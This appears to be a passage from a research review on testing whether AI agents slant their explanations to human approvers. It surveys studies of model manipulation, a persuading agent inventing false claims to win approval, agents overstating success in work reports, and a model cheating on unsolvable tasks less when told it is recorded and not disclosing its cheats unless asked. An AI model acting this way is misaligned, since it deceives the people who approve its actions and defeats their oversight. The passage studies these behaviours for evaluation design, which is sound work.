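When Xu and colleagues had the reports rewritten from the full record at about the same length, readers' accuracy rose by about eight points, so lack of space explains only part of what the reports left out. The researchers also gave an AI supervisor either a fact missing from the report or one the supervisor already had, and asked for its next instruction. The missing fact changed the instruction 18.9 points more often, though the evidence that the supervisor was acting on that particular fact was weaker. These agents were reporting on their work, not asking for permission, so their omissions could easily come from neglect.

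The later check has the advantage of using explanations the agent wrote during ordinary work, when there was no test for it to recognize. However, the check comes after the shop has acted, so it can improve later explanations but can't undo the change.

### Existing evaluations of manipulation and honesty

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is one of the most thorough evaluations of manipulation with human participants. It studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two thirds talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements, and the rest read cards presenting only one side of the issue. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as moving people towards a riskier fund. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to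 fear and false urgency.

In the policy conversations, at least one of these manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had been given only the hidden goal. But the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to people's beliefs or choices, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting suspicious phrases in an agent's explanations could therefore give a tester a poor estimate of how many bad proposals managers will approve.

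The eight techniques on DeepMind's list do not include leaving out a risk or putting it last. The choices in the study also had no agreed right answer, so there was no way to count anything like a false approval.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative design. Three of the 14 models judged all the answers, including their own. On average, they found the targeted behaviour in 48% of conversations. The rate was lowest for sycophancy, at 13%, and highest for "sneaking", at 79%, which means changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it. Sneaking is the category closest to a slanted explanation. But the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the 79% figure doesn't show how often sneaking occurs in ordinary summaries. Also, nobody made a decision based on the answers.

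*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the approval step directly, but with an AI as the approver. One model asked another to approve a request that broke a written policy, such as code with a security flaw. The approval rate rose by 19 percentage points when the requesting model was instructed to persuade, 31 when instructed to deceive, and 6 when instructed to coerce. The persuading model was not supposed to invent anything, but 57% of its conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when the model had no instruction to influence the approver.

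Two features of that study are worth avoiding in a test for the shop. Persuaders could keep arguing after a refusal, whereas conversations in the comparison group ended at the first decision, so some of the extra approvals may have come from the extra attempts. Every request also deserved a refusal, so the results can't show whether persuasion also won approval for good proposals that would otherwise have been refused.

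In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 37% of 435 reports to real developers contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. They also studied a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% of these overstated success. Overstating success would make a manager more willing to approve the next step, but it could result from carelessness as easily as from seeking approval.

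The next table compares these evaluations with what a manager faces at the approval step.

| Evaluation | Who decides | Does it count omissions or order? | Is there a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | Nobody | Only where a summary changes the meaning | Mostly not |
| Ren and colleagues | Nobody | No | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People | No | No |
| Smith and colleagues | An AI overseer | No | Yes, always a refusal |
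| Yang and colleagues | Nobody | No | Yes, from the agent's records |
| Xu and colleagues | An AI supervisor | Omissions only | Yes for the facts, not for the decision |

None of them combines a human approver, a count of omissions and a known right answer, which is what the shop would need.

### Limits of testing

A model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixty programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, and it cheated on 22. With the added sentence "This session is recorded.", it cheated on 6. An agent that recognizes a test could likewise give the manager a clear account of the risk during the test and a slanted one in real work. In 570 runs of three Claude models without such a notice, only one transcript contained a remark that the task looked like a test. But the transcripts left out the models' private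 reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the models hadn't noticed they were being tested.

The tester's questions can also change the result. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of 52. A test that ends with "is there anything else I should know?" is therefore poor evidence of what models will disclose in a shop whose managers never ask.

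A warning may affect models' behavior more than what they disclose. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models' stated reasoning left out about 80% of the influences on their answers, and that telling the models someone was watching their reasoning made no significant difference. The tasks and models differed from Ghosh's, so the two results are hard to compare. Smith and colleagues add that a model that recognizes a test might also behave worse than usual, because it expects no real consequences.

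Simulated approvers are cheap, but they differ from people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones. An AI approver also doesn't get tired or run short of time. Human participants also differed by country, with those in India responding differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The shop could use simulated approvers to discard obviously bad explanations, but it should get its final figures from people like its own managers.

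The randomized comparison also needs proposals that are clearly good or clearly bad. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Many real database changes will fall in between, and wording may matter most for those.

Finally, a rise in false approvals isn't always a reason to reject an explanation, because the same explanation may also get more good actions approved. Suppose 5% of proposals are bad, and the free explanation raises the approval rate from 20% to 30% for bad proposals and from 80% to 90% for good ones. In every 1,000 requests, the shop then approves 95 more good changes and 5 more bad ones. This is a net benefit unless the average bad change does more than 19 times as much harm as the average good change does good.
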